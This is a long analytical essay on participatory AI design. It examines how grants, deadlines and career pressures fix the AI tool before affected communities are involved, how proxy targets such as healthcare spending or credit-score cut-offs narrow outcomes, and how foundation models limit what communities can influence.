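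Some AI projects end without AI in use, but usually only after the tool has been built. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that their nonprofit partners no longer used the algorithms built for them. At one centre, the staff had benefited from the research but chose not to use the algorithm in their daily work. Their freedom to reject the finished algorithm doesn't show that they were asked at the start whether to build one.

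Work inside companies is harder still to see. For *Going public* (2023), Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners at commercial AI labs and found that participation there was piecemeal, that it gave participants no power to make decisions, and that the labs had no incentive to be open about it. Published papers may therefore leave out many projects in which participants had even less influence. They also leave out groups that never write for computing conferences. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed reports from policy institutes, and Lupetti and colleagues say the same about work by activists and community organisations. Including more company projects would probably raise the share that start from a tool, while more community projects would probably lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

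### How to get a real rate

Calculating a real rate would require a list of projects made before they had reached their outcomes. A research funder could draw a random sample from all the awards it made in one year for work with communities, whether or not the applications mentioned AI. A university could sample from all the requests for help it received from local charities and all the approaches its researchers made to them. Algorithm registers would be unsuitable because they list systems that a public body has already decided to use.

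Researchers would then follow each project to its end, including those that collapsed or met with a refusal. They would note when AI first appeared in a dated document and whether that was before first contact with participants. They would also ask participants and organisers separately what had been open to change. The rate should cover only projects in which somebody seriously considered AI, because including others, such as community gardens, would make starting from a tool look rarer than it is. Projects that considered AI and rejected it would count in full.

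A random sample of about 100 relevant projects would be enough to estimate the share that start from a tool to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence. Getting within five points would take nearly 400. Universities, public bodies and companies probably differ, so each would need its own sample. Companies would be the hardest to sample because no public list of their participatory projects exists.

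A cheaper study could start with the 80 papers that Delgado and colleagues have coded. Researchers could ask the authors for their grant applications and first invitations to participants, and check whether these named an AI system. The study would miss projects that ended without AI, and some authors would have lost the documents or would refuse to share them. But for the teams that replied, researchers would have a dated record of how the project began instead of a guess.

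## How do funding, deadlines and careers fix the tool in advance?

A grant-funded project can settle on its tool many months before the team meets the people it hopes to help. Imagine a foundation that wants to use AI against hunger, and a university team that applies for its money:

| Month | Event | Options that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| January | The foundation calls for projects that use AI to reduce hunger | Anything without AI, such as a second van or a benefits adviser |
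| April | The team proposes a model that predicts how many people will visit each food bank | Other uses of AI, such as translating application forms |
| September | The foundation awards a one-year grant for a working prototype and a paper | Spending half the year finding out what the food banks need |

In November the team holds a design workshop for food bank staff, who can still decide how far ahead to forecast and how to display the results. Suppose the staff say they already know which days are busy, and their real problem is a van that keeps breaking down. The team has no money for a van. It could ask the foundation to change the terms, but by then it has hired a machine-learning researcher for the year, and the researcher needs a paper to get the next job.

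The foundation makes the biggest choice, whether to fund AI or something else, first and alone. The Computing Research Association's *Which Humans?* (2025) recommends that governments consult community partners when drafting calls for AI research with social aims, and that they judge proposals on community leadership as well as engagement. With that kind of consultation, food banks could mention the van in January, but a call for AI research still couldn't pay for it.

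### What calls for proposals ask for

Real calls differ in how much they fix. Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Funding AI for Good*, found that calls for AI for social good range from technocentric ones to more balanced ones. (AI for social good means projects, usually partnerships between technical teams and charities or public bodies, that apply AI to social problems.)

A 2026 call, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Accelerate Charitable Giving*, sits near the technocentric end, although it is flexible about almost everything else. Proposals may serve everyday donors, rich individuals or foundations and address any cause, with extra consideration for some. But its first challenge area is "How can AI help people discover causes they care about". The underlying problem is that donors struggle to find their way among so many causes. If the question didn't mention AI, an applicant could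 propose a telephone adviser or a printed guide as well as an AI tool.

Some American federal grants encourage recipients to use AI but don't require it. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a review of federal funding notices, distinguishes these grants, which have another goal, from grants that fund AI itself. Applicants who badly want the money may still propose using AI to improve their chances. The review identified 407 awards that fund AI and encourage grantees to use it, but only nine grant programmes with review criteria or conditions specific to AI.

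*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that dedicated funding for AI in international development is between $350 million and $600 million a year, concentrated in roughly a dozen institutions. As far as its authors know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. A charity may therefore have to promise an AI system to get a grant, but not have to let an outsider check whether the system helped anyone.

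However, some money labelled "AI" pays for work other than building tools. According to the same paper, the largest new commitments to public-interest AI have so far gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, AI literacy and community engagement. A tenants' union could use such a grant to campaign against an algorithm. The label restricts a project's subject, but only some funding calls also restrict what the project produces.

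### Fourteen partnerships from the charities' side

The earlier study *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with *Funding AI for Good*, examines what happens after funding is awarded. It draws on interviews with 16 people from charities, international organisations and government services about 14 AI for social good projects. Their technical partners came from universities, companies and short fellowship programmes. Funders largely determined how the partnerships formed, which problems had priority, which solutions the partners explored and how long the work lasted.

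One interviewee and their colleagues submitted several ideas for a technology company's grant. The company picked one, but the interviewee's organisation would have ranked a different idea first. The grant consisted of three months' help from a student research team, so the applicants had proposed only what students could finish in that time. The students built a language model for analysing policy documents and published a paper about it, but the organisation never used the model. The interviewee knew there were other ways to solve the problem, but "it was all about what [the grant] was offering us at the time".

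Another interviewee, who worked on a platform for sharing humanitarian data, described a "perverse incentive of responding to the donor". Someone at a foundation loves the idea of a platform, so the team builds it with every feature the foundation wants, and it fails in the field because nobody else wanted it that way. A project to track bees in Indian cities with computer vision had funding for a year, which was too short for such a difficult task.

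Funding also affected who led projects. An organisation that works with Indigenous communities on language technology considered leading a grant application, but hesitated because its university partner had a better record of winning grants. In a later round, the funder believed a joint project would be more efficient and forced the organisation to work with another group. The collaboration failed, partly because the other group misunderstood the local context.

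Only 2 of the 14 projects reached deployment: a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, and a platform that helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. In both projects, the organisation approached the technical team, helped choose the solution and secured training for its staff. The election project used simple linear regression, a standard statistical method, instead of an advanced AI tool that highly trained analysts would have had to support.

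Lin and colleagues take their title from an interviewee who wished that research institutes would "come to us first" and ask what the organisation needs. The two successes fit this advice, but they are weak evidence that projects should start from needs. The chatbot grew out of what its organisation called a "constant reach for what is new out there", so by Chang and Dudy's definition it may well have been tool-first, with the enthusiasm coming from the organisation itself. The successes are better evidence that partners should have influence early, whatever they choose to do with it.

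Most of the other interviewees still found something to value in their projects. A government employee in Chile, whose summer project ranked environmental complaints by urgency, came to understand the institution's problem better. Someone who had mapped regions without internet access recalled the models' "wow effect" on the organisation's leaders, although the models were never deployed. Others valued the learning, the contacts or the publicity, which could help with future funding applications. Lin and colleagues call these "diminished goals", because people often adopted them after the original goals had become unachievable.

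Some of these benefits are real. A clearer view of a problem may be worth more to a public body than a mediocre model. But publicity from an unused tool can help an organisation win its next AI grant, so a project can fail at its stated purpose and still look like a success to the people who decide whether to fund another.

### Did the money cause the disappointments?

The interviewees' account of how grants shape projects is believable, and in some cases the link is hard to dispute. For example, the company changed what the team built when it picked an idea that was not the organisation's priority. It is harder to say how many of the 12 undeployed projects would have reached users with longer or more flexible funding.

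The bee project's task was so hard that it might have failed even with three years. Excitement about AI, which affects both funders and charities, is another possible cause. A charity whose leaders want something innovative might have asked for a chatbot even if no grant had mentioned one. In the sample's grassland project, the organisation initiated the work and engaged its own technical team, much as in the election project, but support ended with the funding after a year and the software never came into use.

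The numbers are too small to show whether who initiates a project affects its chance of being deployed. Seven of the 14 projects had an interviewee who initiated the work on the organisation's behalf, and both deployed projects were among those seven. If the initiator made no difference, this would still happen about 23% of the time. Some projects were unfinished when the interviews took place in 2023, so more may have been deployed since.

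Lin and colleagues wrote to 50 organisations, found through English-language websites and reports, and 14 replied. They suspect that the sample favoured projects with more resources or better results. If so, the typical partnership may fare even worse. The sample also leaves out organisations that turned down an AI team from the start, since they had no project to discuss. The researchers did not interview the funders or the technical teams, so the study gives only the organisations' side.

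A funder could test the effect of requiring AI at little extra cost. It could randomly split its shortlisted charities into two equal groups, offering one group money for AI and the other the same sum for any response to the same problem. If most charities in the second group also chose AI, the requirement would matter less than critics think.

### Papers, semesters and tenure

*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical teams' side. The team interviewed 26 researchers, most of them at universities, to find out why projects fail to reach deployment. They cite an earlier finding that 72% of such projects never leave research and development, which suggests that the 12 out of 14 in Lin and colleagues' sample was not unusual.

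Many of the reasons concern careers. Computer science rewards frequent papers with new methods, whereas a charity may need an old method that works reliably. One researcher could publish field work only by "smuggling" it into a paper about methods, and put a lot of effort into improvements "that really were not that useful". One of the study's authors had added trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers. Another interviewee described the position of a doctoral student who spends months on engineering for a charity, with no clear route to a paper, while other students publish three a year.

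These pressures first affect the choice of problem, and later the quality of the solution. According to one interviewee, early discussions can compromise on a problem that is technically solvable but not central to the partner's mission, which leaves the partner little reason to invest staff time in it. Another interviewee described a visit to discuss AI for wildlife conservation. A senior official loved the idea, but the rangers said, "we just need better shoes. We just need better guns." Providing better shoes would not give a computer science department anything to publish. The official and the rangers were also on the same side of the partnership, so a team that had asked only the official could honestly have reported that its partner wanted AI.

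Delgado and colleagues, who reviewed the 80 papers discussed earlier, also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, seven of them academics. Interviewees said that pressure to publish quickly, the need to fund students and tenure requirements all work against long relationships with participants. Many academic projects have to fit into a single semester, and a community group's committee may not meet even once in that time. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing.

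Funding makes an early start difficult even for researchers who want one. If they approach a food bank before they have a grant, they ask its staff to spend unpaid hours on a bid that will probably fail, but if they wait for the award, the plan is already in place. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees started early, setting up a multi-year project in the hope that funding would arrive along the way. When it doesn't, participants can be left with an unfinished project. Researchers therefore sometimes make contact late to avoid wasting people's time, although those people then have no say in the plan.

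### Objectives inside companies and public bodies

Even when a company funds its own AI and needs no call for proposals, someone chooses the aim before outsiders are involved. Kallina and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on commercial AI and interviewed ten of them. None of the ten had set a system's objectives together with its intended users or other affected people. Nearly all said that their own or a client's management had set the objective, so in some cases the developers had as little say in it as the public did. Three used outside views to check whether the assigned objective was worth pursuing, which gave somebody a chance to stop a bad idea.

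In the survey, the most common ways of involving outsiders were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), both of which usually happen once the main features are in place. Although 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Most wanted to understand needs or improve usability, while 11% wanted to give affected people some control. The respondents were mostly men in Britain. Kallina and colleagues advertised the study as being about stakeholder involvement, so they expect practitioners less interested in the topic to report even less of it.

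Once managers have committed to an aim, they can see an unwelcome answer from participants as a mistake in the consultation. A practitioner interviewed for *Going public* remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer". One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Two remarks can't show how common this is, but they come from separate studies and describe almost the same instruction.

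Such pressure can also arise in non-profit work. An interviewee whom Delgado and colleagues list under the non-profit sector complained of performance targets that "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down", and of having to fight management on behalf of the people affected. Another interviewee had to include the project's sponsors among the participants.

Product deadlines also have an advantage. In *Going public*, practitioners reported clearer feedback when they could show people a particular product. One had organised a public discussion about AI models in general, but it lacked focus and, in the company's view, had no useful effect. Research teams without product deadlines, however, had more freedom to try co-design. A company therefore tends to get its most usable advice once the product is already definite and there is less left to change. Data & Society's *Shaping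 AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023) similarly complains that, across the industry, users rarely contribute until it is too late to alter a model or its data substantially.

In public projects, another department or an earlier administration may have made the decisive choice. Lodato and DiSalvo (2018), in *Institutional constraints*, examined three participatory projects in "smart cities", which use networked sensors and data to run urban services. They named three constraints that arise when designers work with institutions: the sandbox, the administrative gap and the ideological mismatch. A hypothetical city that has already bought streetlight sensors could face all three. It might let residents experiment freely in a small pilot that doesn't affect the sensor contract. The officials at the workshop might have no authority over the department that signed it. And residents might want safer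 streets while the city wants to attract technology companies.

These pressures also affect co-design outside AI. *Co-design in the street* (2026), which is about urban space in England, describes co-design under tight budgets and institutional rules, where public bodies may use it to legitimise agendas they have already set. For example, a council that has promised a cycle lane might consult residents only on details such as the colour of the bollards. AI projects add specialist staff and technical contracts, which make changing the plan more expensive.

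### Why funders earmark money for AI

Funders have a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. Many charities could not hire a machine-learning specialist from their ordinary income, and would often spend unrestricted money on people who need help immediately. Earmarked money lets them try work they would otherwise keep putting off. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees said that the technical team was "really doing all the work that we couldn't do", and another felt that humanitarian organisations lagged behind the private sector in using data.

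The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a large funder in this field, argues that investing in AI solutions "grounded in human values" can protect vulnerable people and benefit communities. *5 big ideas from Fund.AI*, a summary by the non-profit Fast Forward of a meeting it hosted with the foundation, gives examples of what charities can now do. Environmental groups can search huge numbers of documents for signs that banks exaggerate their green credentials, and health organisations can distribute cheap diagnostic tools. Nobody would get through that many documents by hand, so a funding call that mentions AI may introduce a charity to an idea it would never have thought of.

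Critics can also compare an AI grant with the wrong alternative. The technology company in Lin and colleagues' study offered students who could build models. It probably would not have paid for extra caseworkers instead, so the organisation's realistic alternative may have been no grant at all. This defence is weaker for a foundation with a general mission to reduce hunger, which could have bought the van.

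Earmarking doesn't always deliver the expertise, either. Gandhi reports in *Technical staff and clean data key to being granted money for AI* that funders look for applicants who already have technical staff and well-organised data. These requirements are sensible for a project that has to succeed, but they steer money away from the charities that most lack expertise. One funder also wanted applicants to include the people closest to the problem.

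The expertise may also leave when the grant ends. Majumdar and colleagues cite a figure that more than half of AI projects with social aims receive less than $250,000. One of their interviewees thought that funders underestimate the cost of project management and long-term maintenance. Another had given conservation organisations money to hire people who could maintain a system, but the organisations needed more support than students could provide.

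The funders' best argument is about skills, but it does not require them to choose the product in advance. A foundation could pay for a data specialist to spend a year at a food bank without asking for a model at the end. The specialist might build a forecast, tidy up a spreadsheet or find that the problem is the van. Such a grant is harder to judge in advance because applicants cannot say what it will produce, and a foundation's board may not like paying for a year of work that only improves a spreadsheet.

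Researchers have some room to act before funders change their rules. Lin and colleagues note that the team behind Data Against Feminicide, a project on data about gender-related killings of women, chose not to apply for large grants early on so that it could first build relationships with its community partners. Other researchers have applied jointly with a community partner for money from outside academia, so they did not have to name an official leader or publish in academic venues. Both approaches are easier for researchers with secure jobs than for doctoral students whose salaries depend on the next grant.

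## How does turning a social problem into a model limit what participants can change?

Even a food bank with a flexible grant has to narrow its aims if it decides to use machine learning. The staff may want to help families before they run out of food, but a model can only learn to predict something that appears in the records. Getting from one to the other usually takes five steps:

1. The team agrees on a goal, here to reach families before they run out of food.
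2. It picks a target variable, the outcome that the model will predict. No database has a column for hunger, so the team uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it: whether a household will ask for an emergency parcel in the next 30 days. Families who are too ashamed to ask now count as having enough to eat.
3. It gathers data. The food bank's records cover only households that have registered.
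4. It sets an objective, the number that training makes as small or as large as possible. Suppose the objective is to make as few wrong predictions as possible. If 5% of households ask for a parcel each month, a model that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time and finds nobody. The team can make a missed family count for more than an unnecessary phone call, but somebody has to decide how much more.
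5. It chooses a threshold, the score above which a volunteer phones the household. If volunteers can make only 40 calls a week, that limit may decide the matter.

Participants could question any of these steps, but later changes can't undo earlier ones. If families win a lower threshold, volunteers will phone more of the households likely to ask for parcels, while those that never ask stay at the bottom of the list.

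Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem either, because teams test a model on records held back from training, and those records have the same gaps. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of policing, where arrests often stand in for crime. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, a model can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about crime.

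### How a good customer became a credit score

Teams rarely follow the steps in order, because they go back and change the target when they lack enough data. Passi and Barocas saw this during six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist in 2017. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor or short credit histories who wanted a car loan. It sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

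CarCorp's business team decided that a good lead was someone who could get a loan. Dealers had different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved. The data scientists said matching was impossible without this information and advised the business team to start collecting it.

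The two teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had. Dealers cared about credit scores, and CarCorp had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became sorting people by whether they scored above or below 500. Many scores came as ranges that included 500, such as 476 to 525. The models were at best slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Free tax data didn't help, and the team would have had to buy commercial data to find out whether it did. Two months later, the company halted the project.

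Everyone involved could still describe the goal as improving the quality of leads, but the change mattered to the people who wanted loans. Matching gave almost all of them a chance of reaching a dealer. With the cut-off, people with credit scores below 500 might never reach one, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. They found that the staff never explicitly debated these questions of fairness, and that costs, business needs and the available data did far more to shape the target.

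This was one project, which Passi and Barocas chose because the shifts were easy to see, though they noticed similar patterns in several others at the company. No borrowers took part. If some had joined after the teams settled on 500, they could have argued for 480 but might never have learned that matching had been an option. They might also have objected that "quality" meant quality for the dealers, since a borrower would probably call a lead good if it ended in a loan they could repay. CarCorp had chosen data science before anyone defined quality, and when the data ran short, the teams changed the definition rather than the method.

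### Spending in place of illness

A similar substitution affected patients in American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that health systems use to select patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The software in the study predicted how much each patient would cost the following year.

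Predicting costs made some sense because sicker patients cost more on average, insurance claims record costs in detail, and the extra care was partly meant to save money. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, which automatically put patients forward for extra care if their risk scores were in the top 3%. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the gap, the researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust. The scores were based on predicted cost, so a Black patient was typically sicker than a white patient with the same score. At the cut-off for extra care, Black patients had an average of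 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the share to 46.5%. A working model would probably raise it less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses and a model has to predict them. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. Neither test measured how much the extra care would improve the selected patients' health.

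Doctors could have corrected some of the error, because the hospital asked them to consider every patient with a score in the top 45% and gave them information from the patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and selecting the patients with the most predicted illnesses would have produced 26.9%. The doctors changed little through their say in individual decisions, and they had no say in what the score measured.

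The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with costs, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

A proxy can also enter through a model's inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis helped predict strokes, apparently because they identified people who used a lot of healthcare. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected in the health-spending case. Patients who are allowed to question only the model's target could therefore miss problems with its inputs.

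### Two patients and a cut-off

An invented example shows why it matters which step participants can change. Ana and Ben each have four chronic illnesses. Ana lives near the hospital and sees several specialists, so her care will cost $8,000 next year. Ben has no car and loses pay when he misses a shift, so he puts off appointments and his care will cost $5,000. The model predicts both costs perfectly, and patients get a nurse if their care will cost more than $7,000, so Ana gets one and Ben doesn't. A third patient, Carla, has only two illnesses, but her care will cost $6,000.

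| What patients may discuss | What they change | Who gets a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | Larger type and clearer colours | Ana |
| The explanation | A message telling Ben that his predicted cost is too low | Ana |
| The threshold | A cut-off of $4,500 | Ana, Carla and Ben, if there are enough nurses |
| The target | Four or more chronic illnesses in place of cost | Ana and Ben |

Any cost cut-off that admits Ben also admits Carla, who is less ill. If the hospital has only two places, Ben never gets one. Better cost data would not help him, because the model already predicts costs perfectly. A clear explanation might help him spot the mistake, but he would still need someone with the authority to change what the model predicts to act on his complaint.

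### Would earlier participation have prevented the error?

Using healthcare spending as a proxy for sickness assumes that sicker people have spent more on care in the past and that nothing else affects spending. Martin and colleagues argue that Black patients who had struggled to get treatment could probably have challenged that assumption while the team was formulating the problem. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), they add that funders and product managers make major design decisions based on their own incomplete theories of what causes a problem.

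The argument is plausible, but neither paper tests it, and there is reason to doubt it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients incur lower costs at the same level of need. Developers who overlooked this published research could also have overlooked a patient's comment, though a person in the room is harder to ignore.

Patients might also have objected and been overruled. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs, so a developer whose algorithm predicted something else risked looking worse to buyers. To object, patients would also have needed to know that the score measured spending. A patient who has put off seeing a doctor knows that her own bills don't reflect her need for care, but she doesn't know whether the same is true of a whole group.

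The manufacturer agreed to work on a new target after seeing the figures, so it might have listened to patients earlier. But the figures came from the records of nearly 50,000 people, which a workshop could not have supplied.

Researchers could settle some of this with an experiment that gives 60 development teams the same hospital data and brief. Twenty teams would work alone, 20 would work with patients who could veto the target, and 20 would only have to answer a question from the bias checklist about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. If the checklist prevented the error as often as the patients did, a reminder would be enough to prevent that particular error. Patients might still raise questions that the checklist leaves out, such as whether the hospital should be rationing nurses by score at all.

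### The participatory ceiling

The hospital's software had one purpose, so patients could at least have asked what it predicted. A foundation model has no single purpose, and its developer trains it on a vast collection of text or images before anyone knows which clinics and schools will use it. By the time a clinic invites patients to help design a chatbot built on the model, the developer has already chosen the data and the training objective.

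Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, call the resulting limit on communities' influence the "participatory ceiling". They reviewed the main ways developers invite outside input. In one, paid raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train the model further. In another, called red teaming, outside experts try to make a model misbehave. For its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model or suggest their own. The developers kept the principles with broad support and dropped more divisive ones, including those on whether the model should put individual or collective good first. None of these methods lets participants decide whether to build the model, what data to train it on or how to use it.

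Suresh and colleagues give two reasons why participants have limited influence over foundation models. Companies have little incentive to share control, and participation relies on local knowledge, whereas a foundation model is meant to work everywhere. A teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but she would find it much harder to say whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for every user of a language model. The second problem would remain even if a government or a university built the model.

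They therefore propose two layers on top of the foundation. The middle layer, or "subfloor", contains shared data, models and rules for one field. Bodies such as charities, unions or local governments would own it. The "surface" layer is a particular application. For software that transcribes medical appointments, patient groups might pool recordings of different accents and dialects, adapt a speech model to them and check it for known harms. Each clinic would then decide with its own patients whether to use the software. The subfloor's owners could also put pressure on the companies behind the foundation. For example, a media union could bargain with AI companies over the use of its members' articles.

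These cases are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They acknowledge that a middle layer that covers a very broad area, such as the whole English language, could concentrate power again. Elmqvist and colleagues object that the layers are an organisational workaround rather than a full design process.

Journalism has come closest to trying the idea. In *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) explored what a language model designed with journalists could look like. According to the Brown University Data Science Institute (2026), interviews with about 20 people connected to American newsrooms showed demand for an alternative to the big technology companies, but also shrinking resources and a split between news organisations that make deals with AI companies and those that resist them. Fordham University's *Aimee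 Rinehart* records that the work led to a framework called the Newsroom Tooling Alliance. At a follow-up workshop, participants were still brainstorming how newsrooms could own AI together.

### What prompting, fine-tuning and open weights change

The ceiling applies to the foundation model itself, but by 2026 communities had several ways to adapt such a model without retraining it from scratch. The easiest is prompting, which means giving the model written instructions. Suppose Ben's hospital uses a language model to read patients' files. A nurse could replace "Who will cost the most?" with "Whose illnesses are getting worse?" in a minute, whereas the developer of the older software had to define a new target and retrain the model. A foundation model can give patients and staff more say in choosing the target if the hospital lets them edit the prompt.

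Senior editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia had a good deal of control over how its chatbot would answer questions. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops where they criticised a prototype and developed a standard for its answers. The editors worried that the chatbot would repeat outdated articles and that its formal tone would not suit the encyclopedia's many young readers. The group agreed to filter and weight the sources and to redesign the tone. But the project had decided before the workshops that the chatbot would answer only from the encyclopedia's content and turn away other questions. The editors' standard covered the quality of the chatbot's answers, but not whether it should respond at all. The underlying model also came already trained, with its developer's values built in.

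Instructions may also fail to convey what a community cares about. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether models could recognise the posts that particular online communities value. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two small models scored 0.64 and 0.65 after further training on the communities' data. They beat every model that was only prompted, including GPT-4o, which is roughly 100 times larger. These scores are modest, and models newer than GPT-4o might need less of this training.

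Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, changes the model itself and now takes fairly little computing power. In early experiments for *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025), a method that needs much less computation matched the results of full fine-tuning. The training examples came from posts that community members had already written, so a model can learn to sound like a community without anyone in it having decided anything.

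*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that a model's original training data already carry norms and omissions, so a community that fine-tunes the model has no neutral version to recover. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for instance, is censored partly by external filters and partly in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A community that downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, but the censorship in the weights remains unless further training removes it.

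A community that can download a model's weights can also run the model on its own machines and keep using the same version even if the developer withdraws it. Smaller models no longer fit the argument, cited by Suresh and colleagues in 2024, that only a handful of institutions had the resources to deploy a foundation model. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied a Reddit forum whose members adapt open models and run them locally. These members still depend on one another's skills and often share compressed models without any standard test of how much quality was lost in compression. Training a competitive model from scratch remains too expensive for almost everyone.

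Communities can also help decide what counts as a good output. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers worked with three communities on criteria for judging pictures of objects from their cultures. Participants contributed knowledge that is hard to capture with reference images and automated methods. Their criteria can show that a model draws an object badly, but the model's developer still decides whether to respond.

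Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model cannot recover information that nobody wrote down. Ben seldom sees a doctor, so his file contains little, and a model that searches it for signs of worsening illness may still rank him below Ana. Patients who know people like Ben could tell the hospital this and might suggest sending a nurse to his home.

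## How do gaps in knowledge decide which options are considered?

A home visit might occur to Ben's neighbours at once but never to the engineers who built the hospital's model. Scheall and Crutchfield offer an explanation in *The Priority of the Epistemic*, arguing that ignorance removes options before anyone weighs them.

### Ignorance as a filter

Scheall and Crutchfield use the term "epistemic burden" for everything a person would still have to learn, both facts and skills, to reach a goal deliberately and not by luck. When a car breaks down, someone who knows nothing about engines thinks of calling a mechanic. Repairing the car at home either doesn't occur to them or looks much less attractive. Scheall and Crutchfield think this sorting happens before conscious thought. Ignorance first removes the options that seem impossible and lowers the rank of difficult ones, and only then does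 the person compare what is left by cost, prudence or morality. Difficult options therefore start at a disadvantage, though people sometimes choose one because it is worth more to them.

People filter options by how large a burden each one seems to be, and they can misjudge that burden because they are unaware of some gaps in their knowledge. Ignorance can therefore also make an option look too easy. A charity director who has watched an impressive demonstration may put a chatbot near the top of the list because she doesn't know how much work it takes to maintain one.

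Suppose a housing association wants fewer tenants to fall behind with their rent, and hires engineers to build a model that predicts who will. Rent is due on the 1st of the month, but many tenants get their wages on the 5th, so the model counts them as late payers every month. The engineers could set the model to ignore debts less than a week old, but a tenant who knows nothing about models is unlikely to ask for that. The association could also change the due date in the tenancy agreement, or pay someone to keep the rent office open in the evening, but engineers who know nothing about tenancies or rent offices may not think of either.

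Chang and Dudy cite Scheall and Crutchfield on the tenants' side of this gap. Applying the argument to the engineers is an inference, since Scheall and Crutchfield don't mention designers in it, but it fits what they say about deciding for other people. Someone who decides for another person has to learn what that person's interests are, what would serve them, and how to bring it about. The decider's own ignorance still limits which options they consider. The resulting list "need look nothing like" the one the other person would have drawn up, and it may leave out the best option for that person.

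Scheall and Crutchfield base the claim about filtering on introspection, not experiments, and their defence of it makes it hard to refute. If someone ignorant of cars suddenly thinks "I could fix it myself", they suggest that something must have made her less ignorant, such as seeing a neighbour change the oil. By that reasoning, any option that occurs to someone is proof that they already knew something about it. Incentives could explain the engineers' silence instead. The engineers probably pay rent themselves and know that due dates exist, but nobody has hired them to change one. Explaining tenancy agreements to them would lengthen their short list of options only if the cause were ignorance.

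The argument also affects who is to blame. Scheall and Crutchfield discuss a social worker with more than 150 cases who fails to notice that a child is in danger. They argue that it is wrong to say she should have known, because she could not have found out by deliberate effort, and that if anyone failed, it was the government that organised her department. Engineers who never meet a housing officer are in a similar position. The managers who planned the project without housing officers had more opportunity to prevent the mistake.

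### Who creates the choices?

Somebody may know about the due date, but the idea may still never reach the project's list of options. In *Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD*, Bratteteig and Wagner (2014) divide design into four activities: creating choices, selecting among them, making them concrete, and evaluating the result. They use these activities to compare projects they had taken part in. In the Florence project, nurses helped design a computer system for their hospital ward. Sisom was a tool that let seriously ill children report their symptoms before seeing a doctor.

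| Activity | Florence | Sisom |
|---|---|---|
| Creating choices | Nurses proposed uses after training sessions and practice with new interfaces | Healthy schoolchildren, standing in for ill ones, drew pictures and told stories about symptoms |
| Selecting | Nurses and designers each ranked the options, then negotiated | Designers chose later from videos and drawings, without the children |
| Making concrete | Nurses sketched the screen and designers programmed it | Designers built it, using the children's own words for medical terms |
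| Evaluating | Nurses checked an early version before designers programmed one for real patient data | Schoolchildren tried prototypes in a bed; children with cancer tested it only when it was almost finished |

The nurses' first priority was support for the meeting where one shift reports to the next. The task seemed technically unchallenging, but the designers had learned enough about nursing to accept the nurses' arguments. The ward used the system until the machine broke down, and the hospital later used it as the specification for a new system. The nurses and designers had learned from each other before they negotiated. If only the nurses had been trained, the designers might have dismissed the shift report as too dull to build.

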